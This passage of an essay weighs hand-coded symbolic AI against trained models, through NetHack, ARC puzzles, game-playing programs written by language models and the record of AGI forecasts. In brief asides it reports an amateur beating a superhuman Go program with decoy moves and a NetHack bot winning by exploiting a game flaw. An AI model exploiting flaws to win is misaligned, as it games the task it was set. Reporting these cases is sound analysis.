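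A learning program has to discover such rules from the score, which is hard when a mistake and its consequence are far apart. A character may starve because it stayed on the upper levels thousands of turns earlier, where there was too little to eat, and the program gets no signal connecting the two events. Hambro and colleagues also note that nobody had a good way to give a learning program the advice in NetHack's large online guides, while people writing rules could read them.

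Sutton could reply that the contest used too little computing power to test his claim. One of the starting programs given to teams using neural networks had trained for less than a day on a single graphics card. Piterbarg and colleagues tested part of this reply by recording AutoAscend's games and training networks to imitate them. Their best network more than doubled the median score of earlier ones trained only on recorded games, but making the networks larger was not enough to match AutoAscend. Their experiments were still small compared with the training of a leading language model. In 2024 researchers tried general language models on NetHack without special training, and the best made less than 2 per cent progress towards winning. Models have improved so much since then that it is uncertain whether AutoAscend would still beat the best ones in 2026.

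AutoAscend also won with a modest score. Its median was 5,300, while NetHack players regard anything below 2,000 as a beginner's score and games that people win average nearly seven million. No entry came close to winning the game. An older hand-written program, BotHack, had once won it, but according to *LuckyMera* (2023), it did so mostly by exploiting a flaw that the developers have since removed. Hand-written programs scored higher than trained ones here because both were far from mastering the game.

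### ARC puzzles

Players of chess and NetHack can practise the same game for years. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to make practice less useful. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to move every blue shape down until it hits something. The hidden puzzles follow rules the solver has not seen.

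In 2020 the winner of the first public competition, Johan Sokrates Wind, wrote about 140 small functions by hand, such as ones that crop a grid, reflect it or pick out its largest shape. His program applied them in different sequences and kept those that gave the right output for all the examples. It solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. There are almost 400 million sequences of four such functions, so trying all the longer ones soon became impractical. The program also could not solve a puzzle that needed an idea Wind had not written as a function.

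Trained models have since scored far higher than this method. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has added a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and a set of small video games without instructions, ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2020 competition | Wind's search over hand-written functions | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
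| ARC-AGI-2, February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Wind's program was tested on a different hidden set from the one the Foundation uses for commercial models and had to run within tight limits on computing power. These differences are too small to explain the gap between 20 and 98 per cent. The last two rows show the same model on the same day with different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the task to a model and manages what it can remember. Changing it raised the score by 37 points.

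Some of the leading systems on ARC also write short programs and test them on the examples as they go. Their approach is close to that of Wind's program, except that they use a trained model to propose the functions. ARC is therefore good evidence against a fixed list of hand-written functions, but weaker evidence against explicit programs as a way to represent what a solver has worked out.

### Brooks's reply

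People write harnesses, and Brooks had argued in 2019 that successes of this kind always depend on human design somewhere. He made the argument in *A Better Lesson*, which replied to Sutton within about a week. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for labelling images. It applies the same small detector to every part of a picture because its designers knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. A network that had to learn this from examples would need vastly more computation.

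He thought networks also performed worse when designers left such knowledge out. One network trained for driving classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know stop signs are red and can recognize red in almost any light. If engineers fix the problem by collecting and labelling more pictures, he argued, they are still putting human knowledge into the system in another form. He wanted researchers to count everything a method requires, including electricity and the people who design the networks, data and chips. By his figures, a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

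In *The Wrong Classroom*, Bailey (2019) took Brooks to mean that none of Sutton's examples used only search and learning. That is true of AlphaZero, since people wrote its search algorithm, chose the form of its network and programmed the rules of each game. Silver and colleagues observe that their kind of network suits Go, where the same local patterns matter all over the board.

"Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm" describes AlphaZero's network design as less suited to chess and shogi than to Go, because a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns behave differently on different rows. AlphaZero still beat the best programs at both games with almost the same settings. Deep Blue's table for rooks, by contrast, can't be reused for Go. Brooks is right that human ingenuity moved elsewhere, but it moved into methods that people could reuse,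 which saves a lot of work if the aim is a machine that can do nearly everything.

The remaining problem, as one reader commented on Brooks's post, is how to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Stockfish's pawn pairs do this, because they give the network a feature to use without fixing how it affects the evaluation. Deep Blue's programmers had to choose the values as well as the features, and their values for the king's pawns were wrong.

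Brooks's complaint about cost has been less accurate as a forecast. He called the growing expense of training unsustainable, and universities could indeed no longer afford the largest models, but companies kept paying and the models kept improving.

### What carries over from a game

People could not write an evaluation function for chess or Go as good as the one a network learned, even though both games should have favoured hand-coding. Their rules are short and exact, experts have written about them for centuries, and a programmer can test any change by running thousands of games overnight. Everyday knowledge has none of these advantages, so the result strengthens the labour claim. It does not establish how far hand-coding could go with far more labour, and NetHack shows that written rules can win where feedback is rare and books already contain good advice.

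The same conditions made training easier. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate a chess game exactly and with very little computation. Nobody can simulate a negotiation or a child's education that way. Success at chess was therefore weak evidence that training would produce a general intelligence, and language models, which learn from text that people have written, are much better evidence.

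DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that plays chess can't play Go. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that AI systems could master a skill and still fail when the task changed slightly. A program can also fail at the very task it was trained on. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program far stronger than any professional. He slowly surrounded one of its large groups of stones while playing decoy moves elsewhere on the board, a plan that most human players would have noticed.

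## When trained models write the symbolic programs

Sutton's bitter lesson assumes that computing power gets cheaper much faster than skilled labour does. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the lesson would still apply after AGI, when millions of AI systems might be working as researchers and their number would grow as fast as computing power. Patel wondered whether it would then make sense to have them write good old-fashioned AI.

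Sutton doubted that the question made sense, because anyone who had an AGI would already be done. Patel replied that AlphaGo was superhuman before AlphaZero surpassed it, so there might be better designs than the first AGI. Sutton answered that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by not using human knowledge, and he saw no reason to bring in other agents' expertise. But he also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

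Even if Patel's premise is right, it implies only that hand-coding would stop falling further behind, and gives no reason to think it would catch up. While labour is fixed and computing power grows, the ratio of computing power to labour rises without limit, and hand-coding falls further behind. If AI programmers run on computers, labour grows in proportion to computing power and the ratio levels off. Running AI programmers also takes up computers that could be training models, and the AI programmers could work on better training methods instead of rules. Patel seems to expect this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, he said that if language models reach AGI first, the systems they build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

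One participant in an online discussion of the interview expected something in between. Employing a machine-learning researcher for a million dollars a year costs about as much as 30 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If an AI could do that job on far less hardware, spending more labour to save computing power would become worthwhile. Models would then gain many more special-purpose parts, but they would still be trained.

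### Cyc's labour at 2026 speeds

Trained models already write code much faster than Cyc's staff wrote assertions. In 2026 models translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language, with one engineer in charge.

| | Cyc | Port of Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Output | About 30 million assertions | 535,496 lines of code |
| Human labour | About 2,000 person-years | One engineer for 11 days |
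| Output per person per day | 60 | About 48,700 |

The figure of 60 assumes 250 working days a year. At Bun's rate, one engineer would produce 30 million lines in 616 days. Turing's 10⁹ binary digits, at forty characters a line, would take about two months. Writing a line of code may not take the same amount of work as writing an assertion, but the rates differ by a factor of 800, so a large gap would remain even if the conversion were badly wrong.

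The bigger problem with the comparison is that Bun already existed. The old code defined what the new code had to do in every case, and programmers can run both versions on the same input to see whether the outputs match. Cyc's staff had no earlier version to copy. Around 1990 they needed 80 minutes for each rule because they had to find something everybody knows but nobody says, decide how generally it holds, and test it. Suppose a model wrote all 30 million assertions and a person spent one minute checking each. The checking alone would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years, which is an eighth of Cyc's labour rather than an eight-hundredth.

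Models can also help find the facts a knowledge base needs. A current language model, asked what a reader must know to understand a sentence about a horse and a barn, will readily mention that horses have heads and barns have roofs. But it learned those facts in training, and its mistakes would enter the knowledge base along with them. The resulting program would be symbolic but not hand-coded. For most of AI's history those two properties went together, so people seldom had to say which one they were defending. If a model wrote a complete set of common-sense rules that worked, it would refute Dreyfus's view that no rules can capture what people know how to do. It would not refute the labour claim, which is about what people can write.

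### Palm trees and planets

A former robotics developer in the same discussion gave a reason to think that even a vast supply of programmers would not be enough. The argument has four steps:

1. A program that deals with the world receives images and sounds, which are large arrays of numbers. A 4K picture has about 8.3 million pixels with three colour values each, or 25 million numbers.
2. It has to produce probabilities, because most categories have fuzzy edges.
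3. Any function that gets from those inputs to good outputs will itself be a huge, unreadable array of numbers with complications added.
4. The world will always produce cases that nobody prepared for.

The developer challenged readers to write a Lisp function that counts the palm trees in such a picture. The developer also guessed that an army of superintelligent programmers could, at enormous cost, write a chatbot out of explicit facts, but that anyone could defeat it by inventing an unfamiliar situation.

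Counting palm trees in an image is hard to program by hand mainly because the category is fuzzy. Nobody can say which combinations of colour values make a palm tree, just as nobody can list the features by which they recognize a face. A large input alone doesn't make the task hard, since a short program can compute the average brightness of 25 million numbers. Extra programmers help only if they can find a rule that people have missed. Another participant objected that fuzziness may rule out classical logic but not every readable kind of mathematics. That is possible, but anyone who proposes such a mathematics still has to show that it can count palm trees.

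Explicit rules do better where examples are scarce and the subject has a short law. A third participant used the positions of the planets as an example, and their orbits show why. Kepler's third law relates the time T that a planet takes to go round the sun, in years, to its average distance a, measured in multiples of the Earth's:

T² = a³

For Mars, a = 1.524 correctly gives T = 1.88 years, and for Neptune, a = 30.07 correctly gives 165 years. A network trained only on Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars would have four examples. Countless curves pass close to those four points but give very different periods for Neptune, which is about twenty times as far from the Sun as Mars. The law specifies a single curve, so four examples are enough to test it fairly well. This advantage depends on there being a short law to find, and as far as anyone knows there is none for palm trees.

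Many tasks have a fuzzy part and an exact part, which a program can handle differently. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes work by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao, in which a trained network recognizes the objects in a scene and an explicit program works out relations between them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy. Her combined system needs 70,000, and with 7,000 it reaches 92 per cent.

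### Models that write game programs

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write out the rules of a game as a program, then used ordinary search to play it. Their method works as follows:

1. The system plays a few games at random and records them.
2. The language model reads the rules in English, together with the records, and writes Python functions that list the legal moves, work out the next position and keep score.
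3. The system turns each recorded move into a test. If the code fails, the model receives the error message and revises the code.
4. When the code passes every test, or the model has used up its attempts, Monte Carlo tree search uses the code to look ahead and choose moves.

The model also wrote functions for judging positions, and the researchers chose among them through a tournament. For card games, it wrote functions that estimate the hidden cards from what the player has seen. Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the method on ten games, including four they had invented so that no model could have seen them in training. In nine of the ten, the method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that chose its moves directly.

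*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the experiment on two familiar games. At Connect Four, the program written by the language model, combined with search, beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. All the paper's experiments cost about two dollars. But as the title indicates, passing the tests does not guarantee good play. In chess, for example, a few random games might include no castling, so a program with the wrong castling rule could pass every test and then plan around a move that the real game forbids.

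These results are good evidence that a trained model can be more useful as a programmer than as a player, but weaker evidence that models can write down common sense. Somebody had already stated the rules of each game in English, so the model was translating, as with Bun, and the recorded games exposed its mistakes.

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, asked for something that nobody had written down, a good way to play. Weng had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write programs for video games and simulated robots using the model GPT-5.4. The finished programs contained no neural network. Codex ran each program, looked at recordings of its failures, changed the code and ran it again. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the score rose in stages:

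| Score | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 387 | Predicted where the ball would land and moved the paddle there |
| 507 | Shifted its aim when it had gone a long time without hitting a brick |
| 839 | Stopped overshooting fast, low balls |
| 864, the maximum | Late in the game, reduced the shift in aim as the ball came close |

A simulated four-legged robot scored 2,291 with a rhythmic gait that Codex wrote. When the program also planned a few moments ahead, the robot scored over 6,000, which is about as good as common results from trained networks. However, the planner tested movements in a copy of the simulator before making them, and a physical robot has no exact copy of its surroundings to test in. Results on 57 Atari games were uneven. In the exploration game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one program scored 400 by running through 86 prepared manoeuvres almost regardless of what was on the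 screen.

Weng thinks expert systems failed because maintaining them was too much work for people. A new rule fixed one case and broke another, until nobody dared to delete anything. A coding agent can rerun every old test after each change, which would have helped with the thousands of rules in R1. DEC's records support this diagnosis, but it doesn't explain MYCIN's trouble with cholera, which came from knowledge that nobody had put in. Weng also warns that if a system only adds rules, eventually the agent won't be able to maintain it either.

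The experiments have some weaknesses as evidence. Codex wrote the experiment reports. Weng found that the programs needed less practice than trained networks to reach a given score, but that comparison excludes what GPT-5.4 had already learned, probably including a good deal about Atari games. Weng also cannot imagine an agent writing pure Python that solves ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, which is another example of the palm-tree problem.

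### Marcus on Claude Code

A neurosymbolic system combines trained models with explicit symbolic programs. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus claimed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was such a system, and that its success vindicated what he had said for 25 years. His evidence was leaked source code, in which one function in a file called print.ts ran to 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 deep. Marcus thought McCarthy, Minsky and Simon would have recognized this large set of if-then rules as classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

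Several of Marcus's readers objected that nearly all software contains if-then statements. One pointed out that by this standard ChatGPT was already neurosymbolic when it checked users' passwords. The objection seems right, because a function can have many branches without drawing conclusions from facts and rules about a subject, as symbolic AI does. Marcus himself called the symbolic part of Claude Code a mess.

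Marcus also did not make the comparison his causal claim needs, which is to run the same model inside different surrounding programs, and different models inside the same program. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points when the surrounding program was changed, so he is right that the code around a model can matter a great deal. But print.ts could not write any software without a model.

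Marcus has a better example in AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that solves olympiad geometry problems. A trained network suggests points and lines to add to the diagram, and a symbolic program deduces what follows from them. Newell and Simon would have called those deductions reasoning, and AlphaGeometry could not prove anything without them. The symbolic program works in geometry, whose rules people wrote down long ago.

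Scientific American calls the definition of neurosymbolic AI blurry, and Marcus told the magazine that it covers "a very large universe". Advocates of such a broad category can easily turn out to be right. In the same article, Sutton says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection is to the manual crafting, so it applies less to symbolic programs that a trained model writes and tests. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling says she will use anything that makes her robots better, but she thinks Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea.

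### What researchers told AAAI

Supporters of neurosymbolic AI often cite a survey by the professional association AAAI (2025). According to Scientific American, it found that most members thought AI would need a heavy dose of symbolic methods to reach human-level intelligence. The survey's questions were about human-level *reasoning*, and only slightly over 55 per cent of its 475 respondents chose to answer them. Of those, 61.8 per cent put the minimum share of symbolic techniques at half or more, which is about 160 people, or a third of all respondents. The other 38.2 per cent put the share at a quarter or less.

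It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Stockfish, for example, is mostly hand-written if one counts lines of code, but mostly learned if one counts the numbers it uses to score a position. Respondents may also have understood "symbolic" loosely, since only 23.7 per cent thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

AAAI asked separately about scaling, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings applies the figure to all 475 respondents, but people could skip topics, so it may describe a smaller group. People who doubt scaling do not necessarily support written rules. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, but he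 also calls neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

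## How forecasts of human-level AI have fared

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for long enough that we can now check many of their forecasts. Some experts put it twenty years away, as a common joke says they always do, but many others expected it to take much longer. Sceptics have also made forecasts that failed.

### Simon, Minsky and Good

Simon's 1957 forecasts concerned particular feats, such as winning at chess. His best-known general forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite it from Simon's (1965) *The shape of automation for men and management*, which puts the deadline in 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and dated the sentence to 1960, which would make the deadline 1980, but the forecast failed by either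 deadline.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as handling rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines do better. If a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at nursing, it makes sense to leave the nursing to people while such machines are scarce. The passage therefore qualifies Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

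Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In his 1967 book *Computation*, he was "convinced" that within a generation few parts of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, his deadline was 1997, when a computer could beat Kasparov at chess but none could hold an ordinary conversation.

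Minsky probably never made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". He immediately denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said the journalist, Brad Darrach, had made the quotation up. The article is unreliable. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months without guidance, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the article contained many imaginary quotations.

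Minsky later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that hard work would produce an intelligent machine in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, so he could not tell whether Minsky remembered correctly. But McCarthy told Michie in April 1972 that human-level AI might take five years or five hundred. That makes Minsky's account a little more plausible, though Minsky had sounded far more confident in 1967.

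Good, who had described the intelligence explosion, kept revising his dates:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected |
|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in about 13 to 30 years |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines, in 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years |

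### What the rest of the field expected

In 1972, sixteen years after the Dartmouth College conference that named the field, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence answered a poll on when computers would show adult human intelligence. Michie published the results in *Nature* the next year. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected computers to reach that level within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50.

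Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer in the poll Michie reported at fifty years, or 2022. The poll seems to have offered only five answers, so some people who thought thirty-five years likely may have picked fifty. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie wrote little about the method and may not have run the poll himself. Even so, these researchers expected AI to take longer than respondents did in almost every survey that Grace knew of from the following four decades.

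The poll shows that, at least in 1972, not everyone in the field expected quick success. It is weaker evidence about 1960, because by 1972 the respondents had seen machine translation fail and general problem solvers stall. Nobody seems to have polled the field earlier. Still, 63 people answered the question about dates, while the main collection of AI forecasts contains only eleven others from before 1980. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to announce it, so the surviving quotations probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

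Some prominent people were doubtful from the start. Shannon wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within a decade or two, and that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's picture of computers was almost completely false. Minsky added that he would bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Pierce later chaired ALPAC, the committee on machine translation.

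### Ninety-five dates

Much of the evidence for the joke about twenty years comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Two researchers at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, so that "1994, give or take ten years" became 1994.
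- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent probability, he took that year.
- If the source was a survey, he took the median answer. The whole of Michie's poll therefore counted as one forecast.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it unchanged.

Interpreting phrases such as "during this century" required judgement. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline prediction data* that the list includes his own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207. He classed it as non-expert and no longer stood by it.

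The forecasts most often put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. This range accounted for 21 of the 62 forecasts labelled "expert" (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39 per cent). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of these predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

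Armstrong and Sotala had a reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly find out whether they were right, but nobody has seen a human-level AI arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning work that more money and effort will finish, from "insight", meaning ideas nobody has had yet. People forecast grind fairly well and insight badly. Lenat's record fits this, since he predicted how much labour Cyc would take much more accurately than when it would learn for itself.

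The cluster of forecasts at about twenty years proves less than the joke suggests. Roughly two-thirds of them lay outside it. "Twenty years" meant a different date in 1960 than in 2010, so the first forecast can be wrong and the second still right. The comparison with failed forecasts is also skewed toward short ones, because a forecast made in 2005 could have failed by 2012 only if it had predicted human-level AI in less than seven years.

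### What the data support

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' forecasts looked the same as non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used an entry that recorded how the forecaster reached the date, where "expert authority" meant something like an expert's unexplained intuition or a layman's reliance on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons was therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Brooks, Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups.

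Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by who had made them:

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. But the people trying to build an AGI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect one in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, or chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed soon. Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's missed dates fit the second explanation.

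Muehlhauser objected to the sample. He used a version from which AI Impacts had removed survey results, duplicates, and repeat forecasts by one person within ten years, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. Of the 65 forecasts left, 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met through transhumanist mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The Singularity Institute, which paid for the search, had grown out of the same circle, so a search by people from another background might have found quite different forecasts.

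The collection also lacks forecasts from the people who built expert systems. Only three of its individual forecasts date from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of a brain. Muehlhauser thinks this is because the boom of the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow products, not human-level AI. The AI winter was therefore a failure of commercial promises more than of forecasts about AGI.

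### Sceptics who were wrong

Many of the sceptics' forecasts also fail the same test. Dreyfus thought digital computers could not translate, and Bar-Hillel thought high-quality machine translation was unattainable. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation needs intuition, which no computer could have. Muehlhauser found Taube so unpersuasive that he stopped reading after four chapters. But he judged Dreyfus's 1965 critique of the programs of that time largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons".

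The two sides' track records are hard to compare. A forecast of AGI within twenty years can be checked once that time has passed. But only building AGI can disprove the claim that it will never be built, so that claim could go unrefuted for centuries even if it is false. Sceptics' forecasts can be checked when they include dates, and few sceptics have given as many dates as Brooks.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published tables of forecasts about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight. He marked each one "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. He has graded them every January since. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, includes a section on what he nearly got wrong and another on what surprised him, and adds new forecasts on subjects such as humanoid robots and language models. That summer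 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, retired the old tables and graded seven forecasts for 2026 to 2028 early. Four of them were:

| Forecast made in 2018 | No earlier than | Position in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
| Electric cars are 30 per cent of US car sales | 2027 | Below 8.5 per cent in 2025 |
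| A robot gives old people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot delivers a package inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

Brooks looks right about all four. Anyone can do well with "no earlier than" by choosing a distant year, but companies were promising driverless taxis much sooner, so his forecasts contradicted many people at the time. He also admits that he was sometimes too optimistic. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, but he knows of none that has considered it, except perhaps Singapore.

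Brooks allows himself some leeway in grading his forecasts, which he calls "hemming and hawing", when something arrives earlier than he forecast but isn't what its promoters had promised. For instance, Waymo's taxis have no driver, but people elsewhere can send them instructions. This leeway could excuse any miss. In the case of the 50 cities, however, he counted taxis with remote helpers, which made it easier for his own forecast to fail.

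The bigger limitation is that most of these forecasts are about getting machines into streets, homes and orbit, which depends on money, regulations and accidents as well as intelligence. His forecasts about language are fewer and distinguished him less from other forecasters. He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2023 of a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context without falling into obvious patterns. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so he was close. He also expected researchers to agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. Language models are an obvious candidate, but they are themselves a form of deep learning. The forecast that bears most directly on AGI is that no robot will have "any real idea" of its own existence before 2050, though people will still be able to dispute what counts as "real" long after that date.

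### Panels that expected too little

Groups of experts have recently erred in the opposite direction from Simon. Levermore (2023) graded a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers had forecast dozens of achievements. Text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. But Levermore thought the researchers had been fairly good at picking which areas would move fastest, which is some evidence that expertise helps.

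In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions about politics and economics. The median specialist predicted that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists had given a result that early an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on other tests, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. The institute's newer panel may be making the same mistake, since *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert is substantially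 underestimating progress.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

In surveys of researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, the forecast date for human-level AI held steady and then moved earlier, rather than always staying twenty years away. In 2016 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by about 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers that put the date at 2060. AI Impacts got 2060 again in 2022, then 2047 a year later. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys, which probably explains part of the thirteen-year change.

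| Who, and when | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
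| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

The dates in the first two rows can't both be right in any straightforward sense. They are 69 years apart, yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could take over every occupation. The wording of a question can evidently change the answer by more than most disagreements between optimists and sceptics do.

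In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. The median of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, sets easier requirements for its earlier date. A single system must pass a fairly easy version of Turing's test, do well on Winograd schemas and a school mathematics exam, and learn to explore *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could do all that and still be unable to hold most jobs. The later date requires a much harder conversation test and some robotics, including assembling a model car from its instructions.

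AI Futures, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on a milestone that would come before AGI, an AI able to replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. The group relies heavily on measurements by METR, which times skilled people on tasks and finds the length of task an AI completes half the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR put it at 16 hours or more for a leading model that spring. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, so the trend would get there in 14 or 15 months, around the middle of 2027. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a program that fails half of its month-long tasks is not yet an AGI.

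### Whether old failures count against new forecasts

Early forecasts failed for machines that learn as well as for hand-coded ones, so believers in trained models can't attribute the failures to hand-coding alone. Good expected his machine to learn, yet his predicted dates were wrong, as Simon's were. Forecasters of both kinds of machine have also had to guess about something no one has seen, and people who expect success soon still have more reason to speak up.

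The direction of the early errors doesn't carry over to later forecasts. If someone in 2022 had concluded from Simon and Minsky that AI always takes longer than experts think, and had doubled every estimated wait, they would have moved the specialists' date for the mathematics gold medal from 2030 to 2038. The correct date was 2025. The early record is a good reason to take a wide range of dates seriously, but not to move the whole range later.

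People forecasting the progress of trained models can also check their predictions regularly, which Lenat could not. Researchers run the same tests on these models year after year, so forecasters quickly find out when they are wrong about the scores. They get no such feedback about the step from good scores to a machine that can do nearly everything. An expert who badly underestimated progress on a benchmark could still be right about 2050 if that step takes a long time.

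How long human-level AI will take depends on whether it still needs new ideas or only more work. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it needed the Einsteins first. If more computing power and data are enough, companies are already doing the work, and extrapolation is a reasonable way to forecast when they will finish. Most of the researchers who answered AAAI's question about scaling seem to believe that AGI also needs an idea nobody has had. If so, we can't use extrapolation to predict when it will arrive any better than Minsky could in 1967.
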